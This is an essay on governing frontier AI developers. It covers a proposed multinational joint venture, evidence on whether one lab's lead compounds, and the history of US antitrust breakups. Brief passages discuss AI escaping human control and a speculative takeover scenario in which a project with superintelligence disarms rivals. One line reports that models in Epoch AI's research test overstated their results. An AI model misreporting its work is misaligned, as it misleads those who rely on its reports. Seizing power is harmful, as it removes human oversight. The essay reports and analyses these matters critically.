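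The second safeguard is a set of data center kill switches that the leaders of every founding country could use. Forethought admits that the United States might not accept this, and offers a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. This would slow an American takeover but not prevent it, because the United States would keep its own chips.

| Action | Could the United States do it alone? | Could the other founders do it without the United States? |
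|---|---|---|
| Make an ordinary decision, such as approving a budget | Yes | No |
| Deploy a model or release its weights | No | No |
| Unlock the encrypted weights | No | Yes, if six agree |
| Shut down the data centers (original version) | Yes | Yes |

### The Baruch Plan and Euratom

Governments have tried to share ownership of a dangerous technology before. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium mines. The authority would send inspectors into every country, and no government could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

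The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and refused to give up its veto. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go any further without Soviet consent. Forethought's plan could fail for similar reasons, since China would have to stop its most advanced research and trust a project in which the United States held 52% of the votes.

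Euratom, which six European countries created by treaty in 1957, is more modest and still exists. Under Article 86, it owns the enriched uranium and plutonium in its member states, apart from military material. Power companies that obtain the material lawfully have an unlimited right to use and consume it, as long as they follow the safety and inspection rules. The European Commission checks their records and can take the material away after a serious breach.

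A joint AI body could own the weights of the strongest models in the same way, while the developer kept the right to run them. The developer would not have to move its staff or data centers, and the body would have a clear legal basis for inspections. But inspectors could not detect a secret copy of the weights the way they can notice missing plutonium.

### One developer or several

Forethought has also published much of the case against a single project. Its 2024 paper *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* finds the question very uncertain but concludes that centralization is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power.

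Competing developers have to sell good products to many people at reasonable prices, which spreads the technology. Their experts can also examine one another's systems and expose misconduct, such as a hidden loyalty to a company's leader. A single project could adopt rules for the same purposes, such as one letting many companies adapt and sell its models. But its leaders could drop those rules later, whereas a competing developer that stops selling good products loses its customers. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes internal auditors, a risk team separate from the managers, and plans for responding to an internal attempt to seize power. These measures would help, but everyone involved would still work for the same organization.

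The 2024 paper also argues that centralization probably wouldn't slow the race much. Regulation could limit competition among Western companies, and China might respond to a single Western project by speeding up and trying harder to steal its weights. A single project would have fewer systems to secure, but it would be a more attractive target.

The joint venture would address part of this case, since several governments would watch one another and a president could not control the project alone. It would not restore competition among developers. Forethought also worries that a multinational project would be bureaucratic, and could fall behind or make mistakes that let the AI escape human control. Secrets would be harder to keep with more countries involved. The proposal's author has since become more hesitant, and now expects a milder acceleration from better software and a greater chance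 that ordinary commercial incentives will make AI safe, both of which weaken the reason for wanting a monopoly.

Three developers are close together in December 2026, so the arguments for keeping several developers seem stronger. Creating a monopoly would replace an existing check on power with untested voting rules. If one firm already had a decisive lead, that check would be gone, and sharing control of the monopoly would probably be better than leaving it in private hands.

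### What would happen to a firm in the lead

Nine governments could sign the treaty and still have no authority over Firm A in California. The Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that unless a treaty takes effect as domestic law on its own, American courts can enforce it only if Congress passes a law to carry it out. Giving the governments authority over the firm would therefore require some combination of three steps.

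**Legislation.** Congress would have to ban training above the threshold without the project's permission and give inspectors access to data centers. Firm A would keep its property, so its claim for compensation would be weaker than after a seizure. But the ban would apply only to new models, so Firm A could keep using its existing model, perhaps to find ways of training successors with less computing power than the threshold.

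The project could hire Firm A under contract to build its models. The firm would keep its staff, earn a fee, and get larger training runs than it could pay for itself. This is the easiest step while several companies are competing for the work. A firm with a decisive lead would have much more bargaining power than the project, and would probably agree only if the alternative were a ban. The firm might also end up running the project in practice, because only its engineers would understand the system.

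The project could buy the firm, or at least its weights, in a compensated transfer. The price would be $2.45 trillion at the valuation from the earlier example of a company with a 10% chance of becoming a monopolist. Other countries get 10% of the project's shares free, so the owners of the remaining 90% would have to cover the full price. The American part would be about $1.42 trillion, the other eight founders would pay $408 billion, and later investors would pay $626 billion. The project could reduce the cash cost by giving Firm A's shareholders some nonvoting shares in the project, a little like AT&T's stake in Comsat.

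All three steps depend mainly on the United States. The other founders could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment. Withholding it would eventually hurt a leading developer, but they could not take away the chips the developer already had. They would have the most bargaining power before a firm pulled ahead, and Forethought suggests that they form a coalition in advance.

### How far governments have moved

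No government appears to have proposed a venture like Forethought's by early December 2026. At the United Nations in September, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. That week, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei asked the UN Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents, measures that would leave their companies in private hands.

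Some of the proposed founders are cooperating more closely on safety. In October, Britain and Canada agreed to share more information about frontier AI and explore coordinated evaluations (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). In November, Canada joined other countries in a declaration that refers to a "common responsibility" for building safe AI (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). Nichols (2026) reports in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that Anthropic and OpenAI also joined the declaration.

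The closest thing to a joint venture is the European Future AI Initiative, a shared research laboratory that Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland announced with the European Commission on December 2. It will combine public computing capacity with private investment, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reports that it will be a nonprofit and that private partners have promised €800 million over five years. Initial funding is more than €1 billion, and work is expected to begin in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

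The laboratory is meant to make Europe less dependent on American and Chinese companies, so it would add a competitor rather than create a monopoly. It resembles what Forethought calls an "Airbus for AGI", after the European aircraft maker that ended American dominance of the jetliner market. Forethought lists such a project among the threats that allies could use to persuade Washington to share control. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that medium-sized countries cannot match American or Chinese AI alone but can keep some technological independence by working together. The threat is weak for now, because Anthropic spent almost ten times the laboratory's initial funding on computing and infrastructure in a single quarter of 2026.

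## How far ahead one firm could get

Europe's new laboratory is worth building only if a latecomer can still catch up. Supporters of most other instruments also disagree about whether this is possible. Nationalization and joint ventures seem unnecessary if followers always catch up within a few months, but a lawsuit that takes years will end too late to matter if a lead grows by itself. The gaps that researchers measured in late 2026 mostly support the view that followers catch up quickly, while some evidence on AI research supports the view that a lead grows by itself.

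### How far behind the followers are

The easiest gap to measure is between closed and open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the first day a publicly available closed model matched the score of each major open-weight model. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagships were two to six months behind at launch, with no obvious trend.

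Moonshot is a competitor too, so Anthropic's lead over its nearest rival on this index was at most 93 days, counting only public models.

The figure depends heavily on the day it is measured. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and the gap grew by a day each day after that. Moonshot had started selling access 12 days earlier. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that, at that launch, Kimi ranked behind only Claude Opus 5.5 on another index from the same evaluator.

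How far open-weight models lag behind the frontier also depends on the test. On a combined index of many benchmarks, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026, compared with three months in an earlier Epoch AI estimate. The gap in hacking ability is larger. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October finding of six to seven months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

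*How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public questions but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the longer lag is probably more accurate.

Much less is known about unreleased models, and Raschka warns that developers may have reached these scores earlier in private. A chart of Anthropic's progress includes a few unreleased models. dprkay (2026) notes in a LessWrong thread, *dprkay's Shortform*, that two of them share dates with public models and differ from those models by about three weeks of progress. That is reassuring about those two models, but it doesn't show what Anthropic or its competitors have built since.

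### AI agents in the research departments

OpenAI has published the most detail on how much of its research AI does. In *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026), it estimates that in October its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, completed unaided 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the tasks that involved writing code to run models.

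These figures show that agents are useful, but they don't show how much faster OpenAI's models improve as a result. The Rundown AI points out that in an earlier OpenAI report, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human help, and the success charts left out uncertain outcomes. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but researchers had more compute by then.

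Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts of runaway progress are badly wrong. One benchmark-based forecast implied that September's best models could complete tasks almost 27 hours long with 80% reliability. Naam's ratios put the real figure at about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. The gap is partly because the forecast is for a stronger model, but even for matching models, the benchmark estimates are 33 and 41 times too high. Benchmarks favor tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while research also includes plenty of work that can't be marked this way.

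Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive there, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The effect may have grown between the two statements, but an interview remark is weaker evidence of that than a measured trend would be.

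In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results. Newer models did better, but they already knew about the method, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

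### A doubling of speed at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

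METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

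More output from AI does not mean equally faster progress. METR's *Notes* mention that Anthropic's contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI, which is far more than the estimated gain in speed. However, Mowshowitz (2026) stresses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it "could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic is right, it knows some things that its competitors do not yet know. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one indicator in the private version of the same document implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review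 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the models of July 2026 had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Feedback or a one-time gain

A doubling of speed could be the start of a feedback loop, or it could be a single improvement that each developer makes once.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, argues for the second explanation. The frontier as a whole had already sped up by about 90% in April 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate, around the time that developers began training models to reason at length. nostalgebraist attributes that acceleration to OpenAI alone. Anthropic had a similar one in late 2025, which let it catch up and take the lead. Each company doubled its speed once, so the frontier is not moving four times as fast as it used to. On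 this reading, Anthropic simply learned to do on a large scale what OpenAI had done a year earlier.

dprkay's reading is in between. A one-time jump with Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate, fits the published chart well. Both writers had only public data, whereas METR saw the internal evidence and rejected the idea that there had been nothing but a jump.

OpenAI's record of pretraining loss raises the same problem. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes 13 OpenAI models tested on the company's own code. Their loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability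 that models gave to the correct next piece of text rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

This rapid progress could also have an ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of human research and a backlog of computing power almost at once. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but thinks it should be the default explanation, which seems fair. The loss data are therefore poor evidence of a feedback loop, but they do show that a developer can progress very quickly for most of a year, which matters for the size of a lead whatever the cause.

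### A three-month lead worked forward

Suppose that a leader starts three months ahead of its follower and then progresses *k* times as fast. The lead can be expressed as the time the follower would need, at its own pace, to reach the leader's current level. After *t* months it is:

Lead = 3 + (*k* − 1) × *t*

Nobody has measured *k*. METR's factor of two compares Anthropic with its own past, so *k* would be 2 only if its rival had not sped up. If the rival had sped up by 40%, *k* would be 2 ÷ 1.4, or about 1.4.

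With either value of *k*, the lead grows at a constant rate. It compounds only if *k* rises with the lead. The last row of the table assumes that the leader's extra speed is proportional to its lead, starting at 40% when the lead is three months, so the lead doubles about every five months.

| Leader's speed relative to the follower | Lead after one year | Lead after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 7.8 months | 12.6 months |
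| 2 times | 15 months | 27 months |
| 1.4 times at first, rising with the lead | 15 months | 74 months |

If the follower's capability doubles every year, a leader 15 months ahead is about 2.4 times as capable, and a leader 74 months ahead is about 70 times as capable. The first two rows describe a strong company in a competitive industry. The third describes something close to a decisive capability lead, though during the first few months it would be hard to distinguish from the other two.

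Raschka's method would also understate a growing lead, because it measures how long ago the leader passed the follower's current level. With *k* at 2, it would show a gap of 7.5 months after a year, although the follower would need 15 months to reach the leader's current level.

### Leaks, copying and compute

The calculation assumes that nothing leaks, that the follower cannot learn from the leader's products, and that neither company runs short of compute. None of these assumptions is very realistic.

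If somebody stole the leader's weights after a year and gave them to the follower, a 15-month lead would disappear immediately. The follower could also use the stolen model for its own research, so *k* would fall toward 1 if the follower had enough chips. Leaked methods would help less, since the follower would still have to train a model with them.

Competitors can limit the leader's lead by copying its released products. Suppose a follower can match any released model within four months, partly by training on its answers, and the leader releases each model three months after finishing it. The follower then matches each model at most about seven months after the leader finishes it, however large *k* is. If the leader waits a year before releasing, the maximum delay grows to 16 months, and if it releases nothing, copying doesn't limit the lead at all. Interconnects' *My bets on open models,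 mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed developers will be able to train directly on feedback from their users, which a competitor could not copy from the model's answers.

A shortage of compute can hold back either company. If 30% of research time goes to experiments that AI cannot shorten, AI can make research at most 3.3 times as fast, even if it does everything else instantly. This would stop *k* from rising indefinitely. But followers may have the worse shortage. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. A company in that position has to choose between serving customers and doing research.

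### If the first project decides what happens next

*AGI and World Government* considers the extreme case of a compounding lead, in which an obedient AGI soon improves itself into superintelligence. Forethought suggests that the project that built it might then be able to automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed, and use sabotage, persuasion or force to stop anyone else from developing the same technology. The project could still share its power, for instance by publishing the weights or giving them to elected leaders, but that would be the project's choice.

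Forethought calls these abilities speculative. It says the outcome depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts, and how little the project needs from outsiders. It also lists less dramatic possibilities, including one in which progress meets bottlenecks and competitors soon catch up.

There are good reasons to doubt that a private company would get that far. A year of progress at twice the follower's speed would give it a 15-month lead, roughly the difference between the models of September 2025 and those of December 2026. That would be a large advantage in hacking and mathematics, but probably not enough to disarm a state. Frontier developers also depend on other companies to manufacture their chips, and even a very well-designed army of robots would need factories, metal and electricity.

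A company's own government is another obstacle, since it could take the company over by force. Forethought expects such a takeover to be hasty. This protection works only if officials notice in time, which may be hard from outside the company. METR could study Anthropic only because Anthropic let it in.

None of this rules the scenario out. Its proponents describe a speed-up much greater than twofold, and Forethought is right that nobody yet knows how fast or concentrated such a speed-up would be, or how long it would last.

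### Measurements that would settle the question

METR could repeat its study at Anthropic in a year. A factor that stayed near two would suggest a one-time gain, while a rise to three or four without a matching rise in compute would suggest feedback. The same study at OpenAI and Google would give an estimate of *k*.

Developers could also report their pretraining loss on the same text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using this measure to compare companies, even though publishing it "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Anthropic's chief science officer responded on December 4 with the company's own curve. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss does not capture the effect of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o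 and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). In 2026, OpenAI's loss also broke from its earlier trend, while capability indexes did not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use longer answers (summarized in Techkoll, 2026, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*). Anyone tracking a lead would therefore need both measures.

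The size of the hidden lead would be clearer if each developer told an auditor the date an internal model first reached a given score. The auditor could compare those dates without publishing them, which might address Anthropic's worry about helping its rivals.

Epoch AI's test of invention may be the most informative, provided each round uses a human discovery too recent for the models to know about. If models went from achieving 15% of the gain that humans achieved to achieving all of it, the leading firm could multiply its research capacity by buying chips, and its followers could no longer count on hiring people with equally good ideas.

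## What past breakups achieved and how long they took

A leader that improves twice as fast as its nearest rival adds a year to its lead for every year that a lawsuit lasts. American monopoly cases have usually lasted four years or more, and few have ended in a breakup. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, count only one breakup of a monopolist under Section 2 of the Sherman Act in the last hundred years, that of the telephone company AT&T in 1984. Their count leaves out some smaller cases (Grinnell had to give up its shares in three alarm companies), but the only other breakup on AT&T's scale was Standard Oil's in 1911.

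### Standard Oil

In November 1906 the federal government sued Standard Oil, which at its peak had refined about 90% of the country's oil. A lower court ordered the company broken up in 1909, the Supreme Court upheld the order in May 1911, and by December Standard Oil had become 34 separate companies, including the ancestors of Exxon, Mobil and Chevron.

Standard Oil was easy to divide because it was a holding company whose subsidiaries already had their own refineries and managers. It distributed their shares to its own shareholders, but this left the same people owning all 34 companies. John D. Rockefeller held about a quarter of the shares and became much richer as their prices rose, and many of the companies kept to their old territories for years.

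Economists still disagree about how Standard Oil gained its power and whether the breakup achieved much. John McGee disputed the popular account that it ruined competitors by selling below cost, arguing in 1958 that buying them was cheaper. Elizabeth Granitz and Benjamin Klein replied in 1996 that its power came from the railroads, which charged rival refiners more in return for Standard Oil's help in maintaining a railroad cartel. Standard Oil's share of refining had fallen to about 64% by 1911, as companies such as Gulf and Texaco grew on newly discovered Texas oil, so some competition had returned before the Supreme Court ruled.

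Watzinger and Schnitzer find that patenting in oil-related technologies rose by 14.9% after the breakup of Standard Oil, compared with other technologies (95% confidence interval: 5.3% to 24.6%). William Burton's well-known method for getting much more gasoline out of crude oil fits this result. Burton was a chemist at the Indiana subsidiary, and headquarters in New York had refused to pay for the equipment his method needed. The Indiana company built it after becoming independent, and Burton received a patent in 1913. However, Americans were also buying cars in large numbers for the first time, which would have encouraged oil research anyway. The comparison with other technologies may not fully remove that effect.

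### The patents AT&T gave away in 1956

The government first sued AT&T in 1949, hoping to separate it from Western Electric, which made its equipment. Under the consent decree of January 1956, AT&T kept Western Electric. It agreed to stay out of most businesses other than regulated communications, and to license its existing patents, about 7,800 of them, free of charge. These patents included ones on the transistor, which its research arm, Bell Laboratories, had invented.

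Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured how much other inventors used these patents by counting how often later patents cited them. In the five years after the decree, citations to Bell's patents rose by about 17% relative to similar patents that the decree did not affect. Small and young companies accounted for most of the increase.

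Nearly all of the new work was outside telecommunications. Watzinger and colleagues found no effect within that industry. AT&T still owned the telephone network and bought most of its equipment from Western Electric, so a competitor could use Bell's inventions for free but had almost nobody to sell a telephone switch to.

### AT&T after 1984

The Justice Department sued AT&T again in November 1974. By then the company and its subsidiaries, known as the Bell System, employed a million people and provided more than 85% of local telephone service. The department accused Bell of refusing to connect competitors' long-distance services and equipment to its local networks, and of steering its own purchases to Western Electric. The trial began in 1981, AT&T agreed to a consent decree in January 1982, and the breakup took effect on January 1, 1984. Seven regional companies took over the local networks.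 They had to give every long-distance company equal access and could not manufacture equipment.

The market for telephone equipment opened quickly. Western Electric's share of the Bell companies' purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986, and the number of American firms manufacturing the equipment rose from 259 to 403 between 1982 and 1987.

Watzinger and Schnitzer estimated the breakup's effect on innovation by comparing technologies in which Bell had been active with similar ones in which it had not. Patenting by American inventors rose by 19% in the Bell technologies relative to the others (confidence interval 7% to 31%), or about 1,065 extra patents a year. Inventors also tried a wider range of approaches. Bell's own patenting fell by 24%, or about 107 patents a year, but its number of important patents did not fall. This is striking because many people had feared that the breakup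 would ruin Bell Laboratories, perhaps the most productive industrial laboratory in history.

Patents are a rough measure of innovation, and patent law also changed in the early 1980s. But research spending in the industry rose too, and Watzinger and Schnitzer conclude that other legal changes are unlikely to explain the increase in patents. The evidence on this breakup's effects is much better than the evidence on Standard Oil's. It suggests that separating the networks achieved something that decades of regulation and the free licensing of patents from 1956 had not.

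The separation did not last. Congress lifted most of the restrictions in 1996, and in 2005 one of the seven regional companies bought AT&T and took its name. By then, though, the equipment market had been open for two decades.

### IBM and Microsoft

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued IBM, which dominated the market for large computers. The trial alone took more than six years. On January 8, 1982, the day AT&T settled, the department dropped the IBM case as "without merit". By then, smaller machines from other companies had changed the market, and IBM had just launched a personal computer with an operating system from Microsoft.

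In 1969, while the case was pending, IBM began to sell software separately from its computers, which helped create an independent software industry. The legal scholar Tim Wu gives the lawsuit much of the credit and thinks it also made IBM too cautious to take over the personal computer market. Others point out that IBM had commercial reasons to charge for software and had planned the change before the government sued.

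The government sued Microsoft in May 1998 for using its control of Windows to suppress Netscape's web browser, which might have let programs run without Windows. In June 2000 a judge ordered Microsoft to split into one company for Windows and another for everything else. A year later, an appeals court agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly but threw out the breakup order, because the judge had not held a proper hearing on the remedy and had talked to reporters during the case. The appeals court also noted that earlier breakups had mostly involved companies formed through mergers, while Microsoft was a single company with no obvious way to divide it.

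The Justice Department gave up on a breakup and settled with Microsoft in November 2001. The settlement allowed computer makers to promote competing software and required Microsoft to disclose technical details that other companies needed to work with Windows. A court approved the terms a year later. The settlement did little for competition among operating systems, and Windows still ran on more than 90% of personal computers years later.

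People disagree mainly about what would have happened without the Microsoft case. Wu and others argue that it left the company's managers afraid to use Windows against a young Google. Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, argues instead that leaders in digital markets often lose their position suddenly when somebody introduces a better technology. Nokia and BlackBerry seemed unbeatable in mobile phones until Apple released the iPhone in 2007, and no court had to intervene.

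Both explanations could be partly true, and nobody has a comparison group that would settle the matter. Barnett's list of fallen leaders includes companies, such as Uber and Airbnb, that were never monopolists in the legal sense. The explanation that better technology displaces leaders is also hard to apply to an AI developer with a decisive capability lead, because the better technology would probably come from that developer.

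### The search case and its rules for AI

The Justice Department and a group of states sued Google in October 2020 over the contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly. A year later he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser and imposed what Bloomberg Law's *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) calls "only modest limits" on its contracts. Google may still pay to be the default but may not demand exclusivity. It must also share parts of its search index and some data about users' searches with qualified competitors for six years. Google had until mid-2026 to comply with most of the terms.

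The ban on exclusive contracts covers the Gemini app as well as search. Nobody had accused Google of monopolizing AI, but Mehta wanted to keep it from doing in AI what it had done in search. WLF's *United States v. Google LLC* (2026), a notice from a free-market legal group, objects that the decree reaches AI markets the trial never examined. The objection is legally fair, but a separate case about AI apps could easily take another five years, and by then Google might have signed exclusive deals with every large phone maker.

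Neither side accepts the result. Google wants the appeals court to throw out the whole judgment, according to PPC Land. The company's main reason is that people use Google "because they want to", according to Mulholland (2026) in *Why we’re appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*. The states want a ban on payments for default placement. They warn that Google will otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Eight economists, lawyers and technologists made a similar argument in a brief that the Knight-Georgetown Institute published. The Justice Department and Google jointly asked the court to hear the appeals as soon as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

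### Two more refusals

On September 2, 2026, Judge Leonie Brinkema refused to break up Google's advertising-technology business, as *Google Avoids Breakup of Ad Tech Business in Antitrust Ruling* (Katz, 2026) reported. This case had looked like a better candidate for a breakup. Google runs the software that websites use to offer advertising space, the exchange that auctions it, and a tool that advertisers use to bid. The Justice Department sued in January 2023, and in April 2025 Brinkema found that Google had illegally tied the websites' software to the exchange. The department asked her to order the sale of both.

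Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, explains Brinkema's reasons for not ordering a sale and criticizes most of them. Brinkema thought a sale would be too complex and that rules on data sharing and equal treatment would achieve the same result. The government had not found a committed buyer, although possible buyers said they could not commit before examining the business. Brinkema also thought AI might disrupt online display advertising anyway. The order lasts six years, while the government wanted fifteen.

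The Department of Justice (2026) called the outcome "substantial relief". Google must connect its exchange and its website software to Prebid, an open-source bidding system, and may not favor its own exchange when bidding for advertisers. Montoya considers these rules a good first step but points to evidence that Google repeatedly replaced one unfair practice with another. Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'* refers to an appeal by Google in the case.

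The Federal Trade Commission did worse against Meta. In December 2020 it sued to undo Meta's 2012 purchase of Instagram and 2014 purchase of WhatsApp. In November 2025 a judge ruled against the FTC, finding that it had to prove a monopoly at the time of the trial and that Meta by then had strong competition from TikTok and YouTube. In its answer to the FTC's appeal, Meta says that friends' posts make up less than 15% of Facebook's news feed and 5% of Instagram's (MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026)). The FTC was still asking the appeals court to reinstate the case in October 2026 (MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026)).

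Barnett, too, presents Facebook as a leader in decline, citing surveys in which the share of American teenagers who used it fell from 71% in 2014–15 to 32% in 2022. Instagram rose from 52% to 62% in the same surveys, so Meta's position was stronger than Facebook's decline suggests. An earlier challenge to the Instagram purchase might have had a better chance, because TikTok did not yet exist.

According to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, American enforcers have failed in all three recent attempts to break up a major technology company. Trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come.

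### Lawsuits and the pace of AI

The table shows how long each case took, from the filing of the suit to the remedy, or to the end of the case if there was no remedy.

| Case | Suit filed | Remedy or end | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | Nov. 1906 | Dec. 1911 | 5.1 years | Split into 34 companies |
| AT&T, first suit | Jan. 1949 | Jan. 1956 | 7 years | Free patent licenses |
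| IBM | Jan. 1969 | Jan. 1982 | 13 years | Case dropped |
| AT&T, second suit | Nov. 1974 | Jan. 1984 | 9.1 years | Local networks separated |
| Microsoft | May 1998 | Nov. 2002 | 4.5 years | Breakup reversed, conduct rules |
| Google search | Oct. 2020 | Mid-2026 | About 5.6 years | Conduct rules and data sharing, under appeal |
| Meta | Dec. 2020 | Nov. 2025 | 4.9 years | Meta won, under appeal |
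| Google advertising | Jan. 2023 | Sept. 2026 | 3.6 years | Conduct rules, under appeal |

Even the shortest of these is very long by the standards of AI. Roodman and Bye estimate that the cost of a given level of AI performance falls 13-fold per year. At that rate, it would fall about 10,000-fold in 3.6 years. When the Justice Department filed the search case, OpenAI's best model was GPT-3, and ChatGPT was two years away.

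Suppose the government sued a developer with a three-month lead over its nearest rival, and the suit took as long as the one against Standard Oil. If the developer progressed 1.4 times as fast as the rival throughout, it would be about 27 months ahead when the remedy took effect. If it progressed twice as fast, it would be more than five years ahead.

Fast change also makes judges less willing to order a breakup. The judges in both Google cases treated AI as a reason for restraint, since a new technology might restore competition without their help. An AI developer could make the same argument more convincingly, because the ranking of the leading models changes every few months. The argument would be weakest for a firm already too far ahead for its competitors to catch up, but a judge would need several years of evidence to be sure of that lead.

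A lawsuit can change a company's behavior before the case ends. IBM separated its software in the first year of its case, and Google offered new concessions while its executives were giving evidence in the advertising trial. This depends on the company expecting to lose something important. A developer that expected a decisive lead before the verdict might mostly try to delay the trial.

### Conditions that made a breakup possible

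AT&T's breakup had several advantages that an AI case would lack. Telephone networks changed slowly, so a division that made sense when the government sued still made sense nine years later. The company could also be divided naturally between the local networks that everyone needed and the businesses that competitors could enter. The Federal Communications Commission and state regulators already understood the industry, and a federal judge, Harold Greene, supervised the decree for more than a decade.

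AT&T also chose to settle, partly because the 1956 decree kept it out of the computer business and the new decree lifted that restriction. William Baxter, the official in charge of the case, had promised to litigate "to the eyeballs" and resisted pressure from the Defense Department and the Reagan administration to settle.

Standard Oil never agreed to a breakup, and no regulator closely supervised the new companies, but its refineries could not move or change much during the case and its subsidiaries were ready to operate alone. Dividing Microsoft, or Google's advertising business, would have meant separating software and engineers that had worked together for years. OpenAI and Anthropic are more like Microsoft in this respect because each trains a few large models that all its products share.

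### What a court could divide in an AI developer

**Model weights** are the easiest part of an AI company to split because, unlike an oil refinery, they can be copied in full for each successor company. A court could also give both successors the code, training data and records of past experiments, so they would start with the same abilities.

A court would have to divide the company's compute. If each successor got half the data centers, its largest possible training run would be half as big. That would put each successor roughly eight months behind where the undivided company would have been, based on Goldstein and Salib's figure for how fast training costs fall. Cloud providers own much of the compute, so the court would also have to divide the company's contracts with them.

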